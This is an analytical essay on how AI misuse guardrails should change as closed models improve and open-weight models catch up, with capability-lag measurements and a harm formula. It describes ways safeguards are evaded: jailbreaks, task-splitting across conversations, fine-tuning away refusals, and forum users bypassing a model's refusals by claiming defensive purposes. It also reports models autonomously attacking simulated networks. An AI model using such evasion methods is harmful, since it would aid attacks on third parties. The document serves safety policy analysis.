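# How AI guardrails should change as models become more capable and open-weight models catch up

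## What guardrails do, and why two trends pull them in opposite directions

A guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure that keeps an AI model from giving help its developer does not want it to give. Companies that run AI assistants use guardrails to withhold help with things such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they have to reconsider what to withhold with each new model. Two trends complicate that choice. Models are becoming more capable, so they could help a criminal more. Meanwhile, models that anyone can download and run without working restrictions keep reaching similar ability a few months later.

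Both trends showed up in a single week of November 2026. On November 4, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model answers, so anyone who has them has the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi level with Claude Fable 5.1, which the American company Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Fable 5.1 is a closed model, which means people can use it only through services its developer controls or licenses. On November 9, Anthropic released its successor, Fable 5.2.

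A developer in that position has a stronger model ready to release, while an open-weight model that anyone can download roughly matches its previous one. The developer has to decide whether the new model's restrictions should be tighter or looser than before.

### The layers a request meets

A thief and a security tester hired to attack a certain brand of login server would use the same words to ask an AI model for working code that breaks into it. On a closed assistant, several layers of restriction can block an answer to that request.

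The usage policy, which applies before anyone types anything, sets out the developer's written rules on what customers may use the model for. It doesn't stop misuse by itself, but it gives the developer grounds to act later. It also binds businesses that build products on the model, whose users the developer doesn't deal with directly. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, a help page for these businesses, warns that they can lose access if they break the policy.

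The next guardrails apply to the user's account. The same help page suggests that businesses give each of their users an ID, so that Anthropic can trace misuse to one person instead of cutting off the whole business. An account can also give a user more access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. The security tester might therefore get the code through verified access, which loosens restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

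For everyone else, the request goes to a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. The developer can block a flagged request or pass it to a less capable model, called a fallback. Anthropic chose the fallback when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and accepted that its classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests.

If nothing flags the request, the main model may still refuse it, because developers train models to refuse certain kinds of requests. This training is imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, while developers need examples of an attack before they can train against it. One crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks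 on leading models.

The last layer operates after the model has answered. Some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and asks for each in a separate conversation. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks of this kind. A monitoring clause in its usage policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, lets the company "throttle, suspend, or terminate" a violator's access.

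These layers depend on one another. Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot rule out universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. It says it aims to make them take so much time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. That plan works only if someone is monitoring the attempts and can close the account.

### What a download removes

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People often call such models open source, but *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code. Few developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

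Most of a closed assistant's guardrails run on the developer's servers, so they disappear when someone runs the model elsewhere. The developer then has no accounts to check or ban and no traffic to monitor or screen with classifiers. The usage policy may still apply as a license, but the developer is unlikely to notice a breach. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but a user can undo them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples the user chooses. The user can also try as many jailbreaks as they like without anyone tracking the attempts.

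Teaching a model dangerous knowledge it never acquired is harder than removing its refusals. Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

There are also practical obstacles to running open-weight models without safeguards. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is about 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory, so most people will use Kimi through a hosting company, which can add its own filters. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, but they are concerned about the few who are highly motivated.

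Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. A hosting site can delete its copy of a dangerous model, which hinders casual users, but other copies stay in circulation and the developer cannot force a fix onto them. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did when it suspended all access to Fable 5 after launch and later restored it. Moonshot had a comparable option for twelve days, when it could still have held back the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted at the time that the model went live on the company's own service on October 23, with the weights promised for November 4. Developers make the decision to release weights with little shared guidance. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly.

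### Dual use, uplift and marginal risk

Three terms recur in arguments about what to restrict.

Something is dual use if it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A lockpicking lesson is dual use because it can help a locksmith or a burglar. A request for code that breaks into a login server is also dual use. A classifier that has only the text of a request cannot tell whether the sender is legitimate or malicious, so blocking dual-use requests always blocks some legitimate users.

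Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools that person has. In a hypothetical example, if 5 novices in 100 could carry out an attack with a search engine and 15 in 100 could with an AI model, the model's uplift would be 10 percentage points. Uplift depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Anthropic's explanation of uplift at the Fable 5 launch used search engines as its example of another source. The same answer from the same closed model might provide far less uplift, or none, when compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

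Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, such as the models already available. Unlike uplift, which concerns one person and one task, marginal risk concerns society as a whole. It depends heavily on the baseline, just as a new fireworks shop adds little danger to a street that already has nine but a good deal to a town that has none. Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of AI releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk. Anyone who cites a low marginal risk should state the baseline and say whether it rises with every release.

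### The case for tightening and the case for loosening

The argument for tightening guardrails concerns tasks that only the new model can do. An open-weight model that matches the previous closed model can't do those tasks, and some of them are the most dangerous ones. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. With Fable 5, it began diverting most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, in part because its models had become better at real scientific work. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI also tightened, introducing new safety practices in August after finding that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks.

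A restriction of this kind can be worth having even if it only works for a few months, because software makers can use that time to find and repair flaws with the strongest models before attackers have anything as good. In WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, security researchers said that companies defending themselves with closed models may still have an edge over attackers who use open-weight ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talking about slowing AI development in a podcast quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), spoke of time "for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". The same reasoning applies to guardrails.

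The argument for loosening guardrails is that refusals mainly hurt legitimate users when a downloadable model gives the same help equally well. A determined thief will use the downloadable model, while a security tester or a student with an assignment due is more likely to give up or settle for a worse answer. The restriction then prevents almost no harm. It could even backfire by moving the thief from a service that keeps records to a machine that nobody monitors. Open-weight models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which collects that research group's findings, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

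The loosening argument depends heavily on the words "equally well". Raschka's comparison uses an index of general ability, and a model can match a rival in general ability while trailing it in the skill that matters. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag by about four months in general ability but six to seven months in cybersecurity. The argument also assumes a determined wrongdoer. Someone acting on impulse, or without technical skill, may stop when an assistant refuses.

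The case for tightening assumes that the guardrails work. If a skilled attacker can jailbreak the new model anyway, stricter filters mostly burden everyone else. Without some limit, the same argument would also justify keeping every restriction forever, even on help that anyone can now get by downloading an open-weight model.

The arguments for tightening and loosening guardrails mostly apply to different requests. Tightening makes the most sense for help that only the newest closed models can give, and loosening for help that open-weight models already give just as well. The hard cases are requests that an open-weight model can handle, but less reliably or only with a more skilled user. Each open-weight release moves some requests into this group and others out of it.

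### What developers will do, and whom the harm falls on

Predicting what developers will do is different from recommending what they should do, and evidence for one can be useless for the other. A company might loosen its restrictions because customers are leaving for a cheaper rival, or tighten them because a regulator has contacted it. Neither change would show that the new restrictions are better than the old ones. Commercial motives are strong at the moment. Axios reported in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

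Developers will likely tighten guardrails on frontier models in the near term. Many have published safety frameworks, which commit them to specific safeguards if their models reach certain dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such a framework in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30, 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Guardrails on models behind the frontier will probably loosen somewhat later. Anthropic said at the Fable 5 launch that it hoped to narrow its filters as soon as possible and to admit more verified users. Whether developers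 *should* behave this way is a separate question, which depends on how much harm the restrictions prevent and what drawbacks they have.

Who gets hurt also matters. A cyberattack or a biological weapon harms third parties who never agreed to the risk, and the person asking for help is often willing to look elsewhere. Advice on self-harm mainly endangers the user. Someone in a crisis may not be looking for a way around a refusal at all, so the existence of an unrestricted download is weaker evidence about whether a restriction helps. But adults have a claim to make risky choices about their own lives that they do not have over other people's. A sound argument for loosening restrictions on hacking tools may therefore fail for self-harm, and vice versa.

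### Where things stood in December 2026

On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models in Raschka's comparison with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was released on December 1 and scored 323, putting it about six months behind.

These gaps change quickly. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, on a different index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Willison said no open-weight model had ever scored so close to the frontier. By December 4 the gap on that index had widened to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

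## Measuring how far open-weight models lag behind

A developer who wants to relax a restriction because open-weight models have caught up should first check that they have. The usual measure is the lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Measuring it takes four steps:

1. Choose the capability that the restriction withholds, such as writing code that breaks into a server, and find a test of it.
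2. Take the open-weight model that does best on that test, and look for the earliest closed model that did at least as well.
3. Count the months between the two releases.
4. Work out what could have made the count too short or too long.

How far open-weight models appear to lag can depend heavily on which capability is measured. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, in July 2026, it looked close to the frontier, scoring 57 on Artificial Analysis' general index against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Its hacking ability was much further behind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test AI models for their governments, tested how well it could build attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs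 web pages' code. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. The best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

A badly chosen test can also make it look as if there is no lag. In August, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, reportedly beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a security benchmark called CyberGym. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) noted that the model did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

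### General ability

Epoch AI bases its four-month estimate on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The estimate is an average over January 1 to May 28, 2026, when the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points.

The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It treated an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight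 model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, shows why the rule matters. It scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). But the uncertainty range around that score ran from 148 to 159, which includes the central estimates for several closed models released in 2026. A lenient rule can therefore match Kimi K2.6 with a much newer model than a strict one would. A developer who wants to loosen a restriction because the open-weight model gives equally good help should use the strict rule, since "not clearly worse" is a weaker standard than "as good". Someone preparing defenses might sensibly use the lenient one.

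For the three-month figure of December 2026, Raschka measured each open-weight release's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. He took the scores from an Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time, because the firm's better-known index changes its tests between versions. Several flagship releases were two to six months behind on the day their weights came out: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

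Any figure for the lag needs a date, because the lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day each day until a better one appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, for example, grew from 64 days to 93 in the month after its weights came out.

The lag also looks much longer on private benchmarks, whose questions are not openly available. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, set thresholds on each one, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, so each counted as a lag of about 4.3 months. Across roughly 110 crossings, the recent lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

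The likely explanation is that developers train on public benchmarks or very similar tasks, and that developers of open-weight models do so more. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026, fit this explanation. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that has models rewrite programs in another programming language. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

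In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) also suspects that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks, but he thinks their models are strong and that it would be naive to attribute their success to that focus. He says the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new training tasks, which their followers later buy at a steep discount. This works well for coding, but he expects open-weight models to struggle more in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where useful data is harder to get. If he is right, a single index built mostly from coding and reasoning tests will understate the lag in those fields.

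### Hacking ability

The most detailed measurements of hacking ability come from the two government institutes. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which tested skills such as finding flaws in software and breaking codes. The easiest tasks were suited to a technical person with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the hardest required at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months before it.

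AISI also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out, so V4-Pro lagged the frontier by more than seven months on this test.

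AISI summarized the results as a lag of four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months it found in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It puts more weight on the short tasks because it has far more of them than simulated networks. Also, a model that stalls partway through a network may have the hacking skill but be unable to carry out a long plan. But a restriction meant to prevent complete attacks should probably be based on the network result, since an attacker who stalls for either reason has failed.

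CAISI also estimated a four-month lag for GLM-5.2's hacking ability, matching it with Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Its method, adapted from item response theory, uses the pattern of successes and failures to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. The individual scores behind the assessment show how much the gap varies. Mythos Preview, in the last column, is a strong hacking model that Anthropic gave only to selected organizations in April 2026.

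| CAISI's test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on Chrome flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
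| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Every model scores near the top of the scale on the science questions, so that test barely distinguishes them. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. Differences of two or three points mean little, however, since the two institutes' joint assessment later that month put GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, not 21.4%.

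That assessment also tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert this gap into months, and the answer would depend on what counts as reaching the same level. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after a closed model first did so in April, so the lag was about three months if one success is enough. Kimi K3 had not yet matched the best closed models, which succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts.

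An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success. Real networks are harder to attack repeatedly than The Last Ones, which has no defenders to notice failed attempts.

Later estimates fall in a similar range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) is the source of Epoch's figure of six to seven months. It is based on October scores for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model, on a version of the index built from hacking tests. The research group Lyptus used 291 tasks and estimated a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

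Estimates differ on whether open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in general. Epoch AI's figures suggest they do, with a lag of six to seven months in hacking and four in general. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was four months behind in hacking and six overall. These estimates cover different models, dates and tests, so it isn't safe to assume that either lag is longer. The general figure is also not a good guide to other skills. Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

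The open-weight model with the best general ability may also not be the one that poses the most risk. Moonshot said it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, so that model, which lags by three months in general ability, could lag further in hacking.

### Biology

There are few published measurements of the lag in biology. The safety nonprofit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That estimate is vague and doesn't give a separate figure for biology.

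CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it scored only whether the model answered and in how much detail, so a model could score well with wrong answers. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results.

A developer therefore has little basis to say that open-weight models have caught up in biology, even if they have. To find out, it could give the same laboratory-planning problems to the best open-weight model and a series of older closed ones, and have specialists mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. That would take more work than looking up an index, but a wrong estimate could lead the developer to block many scientists needlessly or expose the public to a very serious risk.

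### From months to a difference in ability

How much better the closed model is depends on both the open-weight model's lag in months and how fast frontier models are improving.

The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year over the long run. At that pace, a four-month lag should equal a gap of 14 × 4/12, or just under 5 points, but Epoch measured a gap of 8 points.

Most of the mismatch comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up, so it doesn't mean the frontier must have sped up. The four-month lag uses the lenient definition of catching up, while the 8-point gap is the difference between the best scores. Under the strict definition the lag is six months, which at 14 points a year equals 7 points, the lower end of Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points for the gap. Converting between months and points is reliable only when both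 come from the same rule.

If the lag in months stays the same, the gap in ability widens when the frontier speeds up. If the frontier moved twice as fast, at 28 points a year, the same six-month lag would mean a gap of 14 points instead of 7.

The effect is easier to picture with the length of tasks that models can complete. The evaluation group METR measures this by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. Mozilla fitted a trend to METR's data and found that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, while the length of task that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. The ratio between the two is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time:

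2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. If the doubling time for closed models' task length fell to 2.75 months and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would rise to about 3. Restrictions on a new closed model would then withhold much more capability than before, even though open-weight models would still be 4.4 months behind.

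A gap in months or points doesn't measure how much damage an open-weight model can do. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) used GLM-5.3 to build its attacks on six releases of Firefox, when the model was about half a year behind in hacking. Lagging models also become more dangerous over time, and a developer who looks only at their distance from the frontier will miss this.

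### What makes the lag look too short or too long

Training to public benchmarks makes the lag look shorter than it is, and leaving out unreleased models can do the same. Epoch notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private ones. Released models are the right comparison for a decision about a public assistant, because a guardrail only withholds what the assistant could otherwise provide. Private models matter a great deal for predicting how soon open-weight models will match next year's closed models.

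Guardrails can lower a closed model's score. Mozilla used scores from Artificial Analysis, which tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as the public gets them, with fallbacks on. If a classifier sent some test questions to a weaker model, the score would understate what the main model can do. CAISI avoided this problem by testing the closed models with their filters off. This measures ability more accurately, but it doesn't show what an ordinary user can get.

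Other biases make the lag look too long. One is weak elicitation, where testers don't get the best performance out of an open-weight model. It can come from poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too little computing power. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its setup to them.

A comparison of open and closed models is nearly useless if one side gets a larger computing budget, because the budget can greatly change the results. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. With ten million tokens, it could handle tasks of 10.5 hours, The Decoder reported. Lyptus found that the length of tasks models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was equivalent to about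 ten months of progress, which is more than the lag between open and closed models.

The true lag on private benchmarks may be somewhat shorter than the measured eight to ten months. *How far behind are open models* explains that testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can make a model worse without anyone noticing. Some of the benchmarks were also not fully private. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, which could have raised closed models' scores. Luck may also favor closed models, because the first model to cross a threshold is often a bit lucky, and testers usually try more closed models than open-weight ones. *How far behind are open models* nevertheless speculates that the lag in real work is longer than eight to ten months.

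Scores measured soon after an open-weight model's release, as most are, are also best treated as minimums. Anyone can later fine-tune the model, for instance on examples of successful attacks, or connect it to better tools, and outsiders may not notice.

Lower prices can narrow the gap further, because an attacker can run a cheaper model more times for the same money. At advertised prices, a full-length run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in each comparison always solved. These cost $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, and $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run at The Last Ones would buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro, but the extra runs only help an attacker if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds rather than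 always getting stuck at the same step.

The newest open-weight models are not always so cheap. Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its October launch. Willison (2026) noted that this was the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

### Why past lags do not predict the next one

Every lag in this literature is measured only for levels that open-weight models have already reached, because the lag at other levels is still growing. *How far behind are open models* makes this point about its own results. The data can show the age of the closed models that open-weight models match now, but not when open-weight models will match today's closed models, which is what people usually want to know.

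Estimates also disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it was shrinking in hacking, and Mozilla estimated that the length of task open-weight models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. But *How far behind are open models* found that the lag had been growing since January 2025, and Epoch's estimate rose from three months to four.

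Closed models also improve in jumps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest increases in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. That July, AISI published an estimated lag of four to seven months, based on matching open-weight models with closed models from before the jump. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make a similar jump.

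If open-weight models had kept following the old trend four to seven months behind, they would have taken 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, which was seven months ahead of that trend. They came close much sooner. Five months after Mythos Preview was announced, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, and this shared ability doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 performs as well as Mythos Preview. Still, anyone who had expected open-weight models to take a year to gain this ability would have been badly wrong.

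The next jump came with two OpenAI models. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

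The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These caveats limit what the result implies about the public model. They matter less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that one company's models changed substantially within months.

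AISI hasn't yet published Zero Energy results for other companies' models, so nobody can measure the lag at this level of ability. Open-weight models might take four months to reach it, or well over a year. A developer that restricts this kind of help should test each strong new open-weight model on the same kind of network, with a generous computing budget, and reconsider the restriction when one gets in. It shouldn't set an expiry date based on past averages.

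## Estimating how much harm a restriction prevents

How much harm a restriction prevents depends on what people do after an assistant turns them away, so a developer can't estimate it just from knowing that open-weight models are six months behind. Some people give up or carry on without AI. Others download a different model, which may or may not help them as much.

A simple formula combines these possibilities:

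Harm prevented = N × b × [c − (s × o + (1 − s) × z)] × D

- N is the number of people who try to misuse the closed model in a given period.
- b is the share of them that the restriction blocks.
- c is the chance that someone succeeds with the closed model's help.
- o is the chance that they succeed with an open-weight model instead.
- z is the chance that they succeed with neither.
- s is the share of blocked people who switch to an open-weight model.
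- D is the average damage from each success.

The part in round brackets is the average chance of success among people the restriction has blocked. Subtracting it from c gives how much a block lowers someone's chances.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a closed assistant to break into company networks, and a restriction blocks 90% of them. 10% would succeed with the assistant's help, 6% with an open-weight model, and 1% with neither. Half of the blocked people switch to the open-weight model.

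Blocked people then succeed 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 1% = 3.5% of the time, instead of 10%. The restriction prevents 1,000 × 0.9 × 6.5% = 58.5 break-ins a year. If each break-in does $100,000 of damage, the restriction prevents $5.85 million of damage a year.

The table changes a few of the numbers and keeps N at 1,000, b at 90% and z at 1%.

| Scenario | c | o | s | Break-ins prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
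| Starting case | 10% | 6% | 50% | 58.5 |
| Open-weight model catches up | 10% | 10% | 50% | 40.5 |
| Open-weight model catches up and everyone switches | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0 |
| Stronger closed model | 30% | 10% | 50% | 220.5 |
| Stronger closed model and everyone switches | 30% | 10% | 100% | 180 |

As long as the open-weight model is no better than the closed one, the restriction loses all its value only if the two models are equally good and every blocked person switches. People who say a restriction is pointless because "anyone can just download a model" assume both. In the second row, the open-weight model has fully caught up, but the restriction still prevents more than two-thirds as many break-ins as before because half of the blocked people never switch.

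The last two rows show why a more capable closed model strengthens the case for restricting it. Even if everyone who is blocked switches to the open-weight model, they will be using a much less capable one. Part of the restriction's benefit is temporary. If the open-weight model later also reached 30% and half of the blocked people switched to it, the restriction would prevent 130.5 break-ins a year instead of 220.5.

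D can matter more than everything else in the formula. Suppose only 20 people a year try to get help with a biological weapon, the restriction blocks 18 of them, and each block lowers that person's chance of success from 1% to 0.5%. The restriction then prevents 0.09 attacks a year, or about one every 11 years. If each attack would kill 10,000 people, the restriction saves an average of 900 lives a year. These numbers are invented too, but they show that a restriction that almost never makes a difference can prevent more harm than one that stops dozens of thefts.

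It is easy to confuse b, the share of people a classifier stops, with the share of *requests* it blocks. If a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and each rewording has an independent chance of getting through, someone who tries five times will succeed at least once 41% of the time. If everyone tried five times, b would be 59%, not 90%.

The formula also counts only a restriction's benefits, not the harm it causes. A restriction that prevents 58.5 break-ins could still do more harm than good if it stops security testers from finding the flaws that allow a hundred others.

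### When a restriction prevents nothing

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, set out what would have to be true for a developer to drop a safeguard without adding any misuse risk. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, and were examining safety frameworks that let developers weaken their safeguards when a rival's are weaker. Even if the rival's model is equally capable, they argue, three conditions have to hold:

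- Awareness: bad actors know about the rival's model.
- Low switching costs: they can move to it with little friction.
- No complementarities: they gain nothing from using the two models together.

Williams and colleagues called the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

Awareness of other models and the difficulty of switching to them both affect s. Someone planning an attack may not know which model would help most and may just use a famous one. Even someone who knows may not be able to switch, since an open-weight model can take a lot of computing power and effort to set up.

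That assessment dates from October 2025, and hackers seem to have overcome both obstacles since. A security consultant told Axios for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak. Some got past its refusals just by telling it they wanted to protect their company from attack.

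Switching between models has also become easier. *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (정, 2026) describes ARTEX, a hacking tool that a Chinese security engineer built to help organizations find weaknesses in their own networks. The tool sends work to separate AI models such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and users can choose which ones. For someone already using such a tool, a refusal from one model may delay them only as long as it takes to connect another.

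This evidence is about hackers, who have forums, shared tools and technical skills. A lone novice interested in pathogens may have none of these, so it would be a mistake to apply a high value of s from hacking to biology.

The third condition affects c. Williams and colleagues cite *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) for the point that two models with different strengths can enable more harm together than either could alone. For example, a strong closed model might solve a hard programming problem that looks innocent, while a weaker model without safeguards handles the openly criminal steps.

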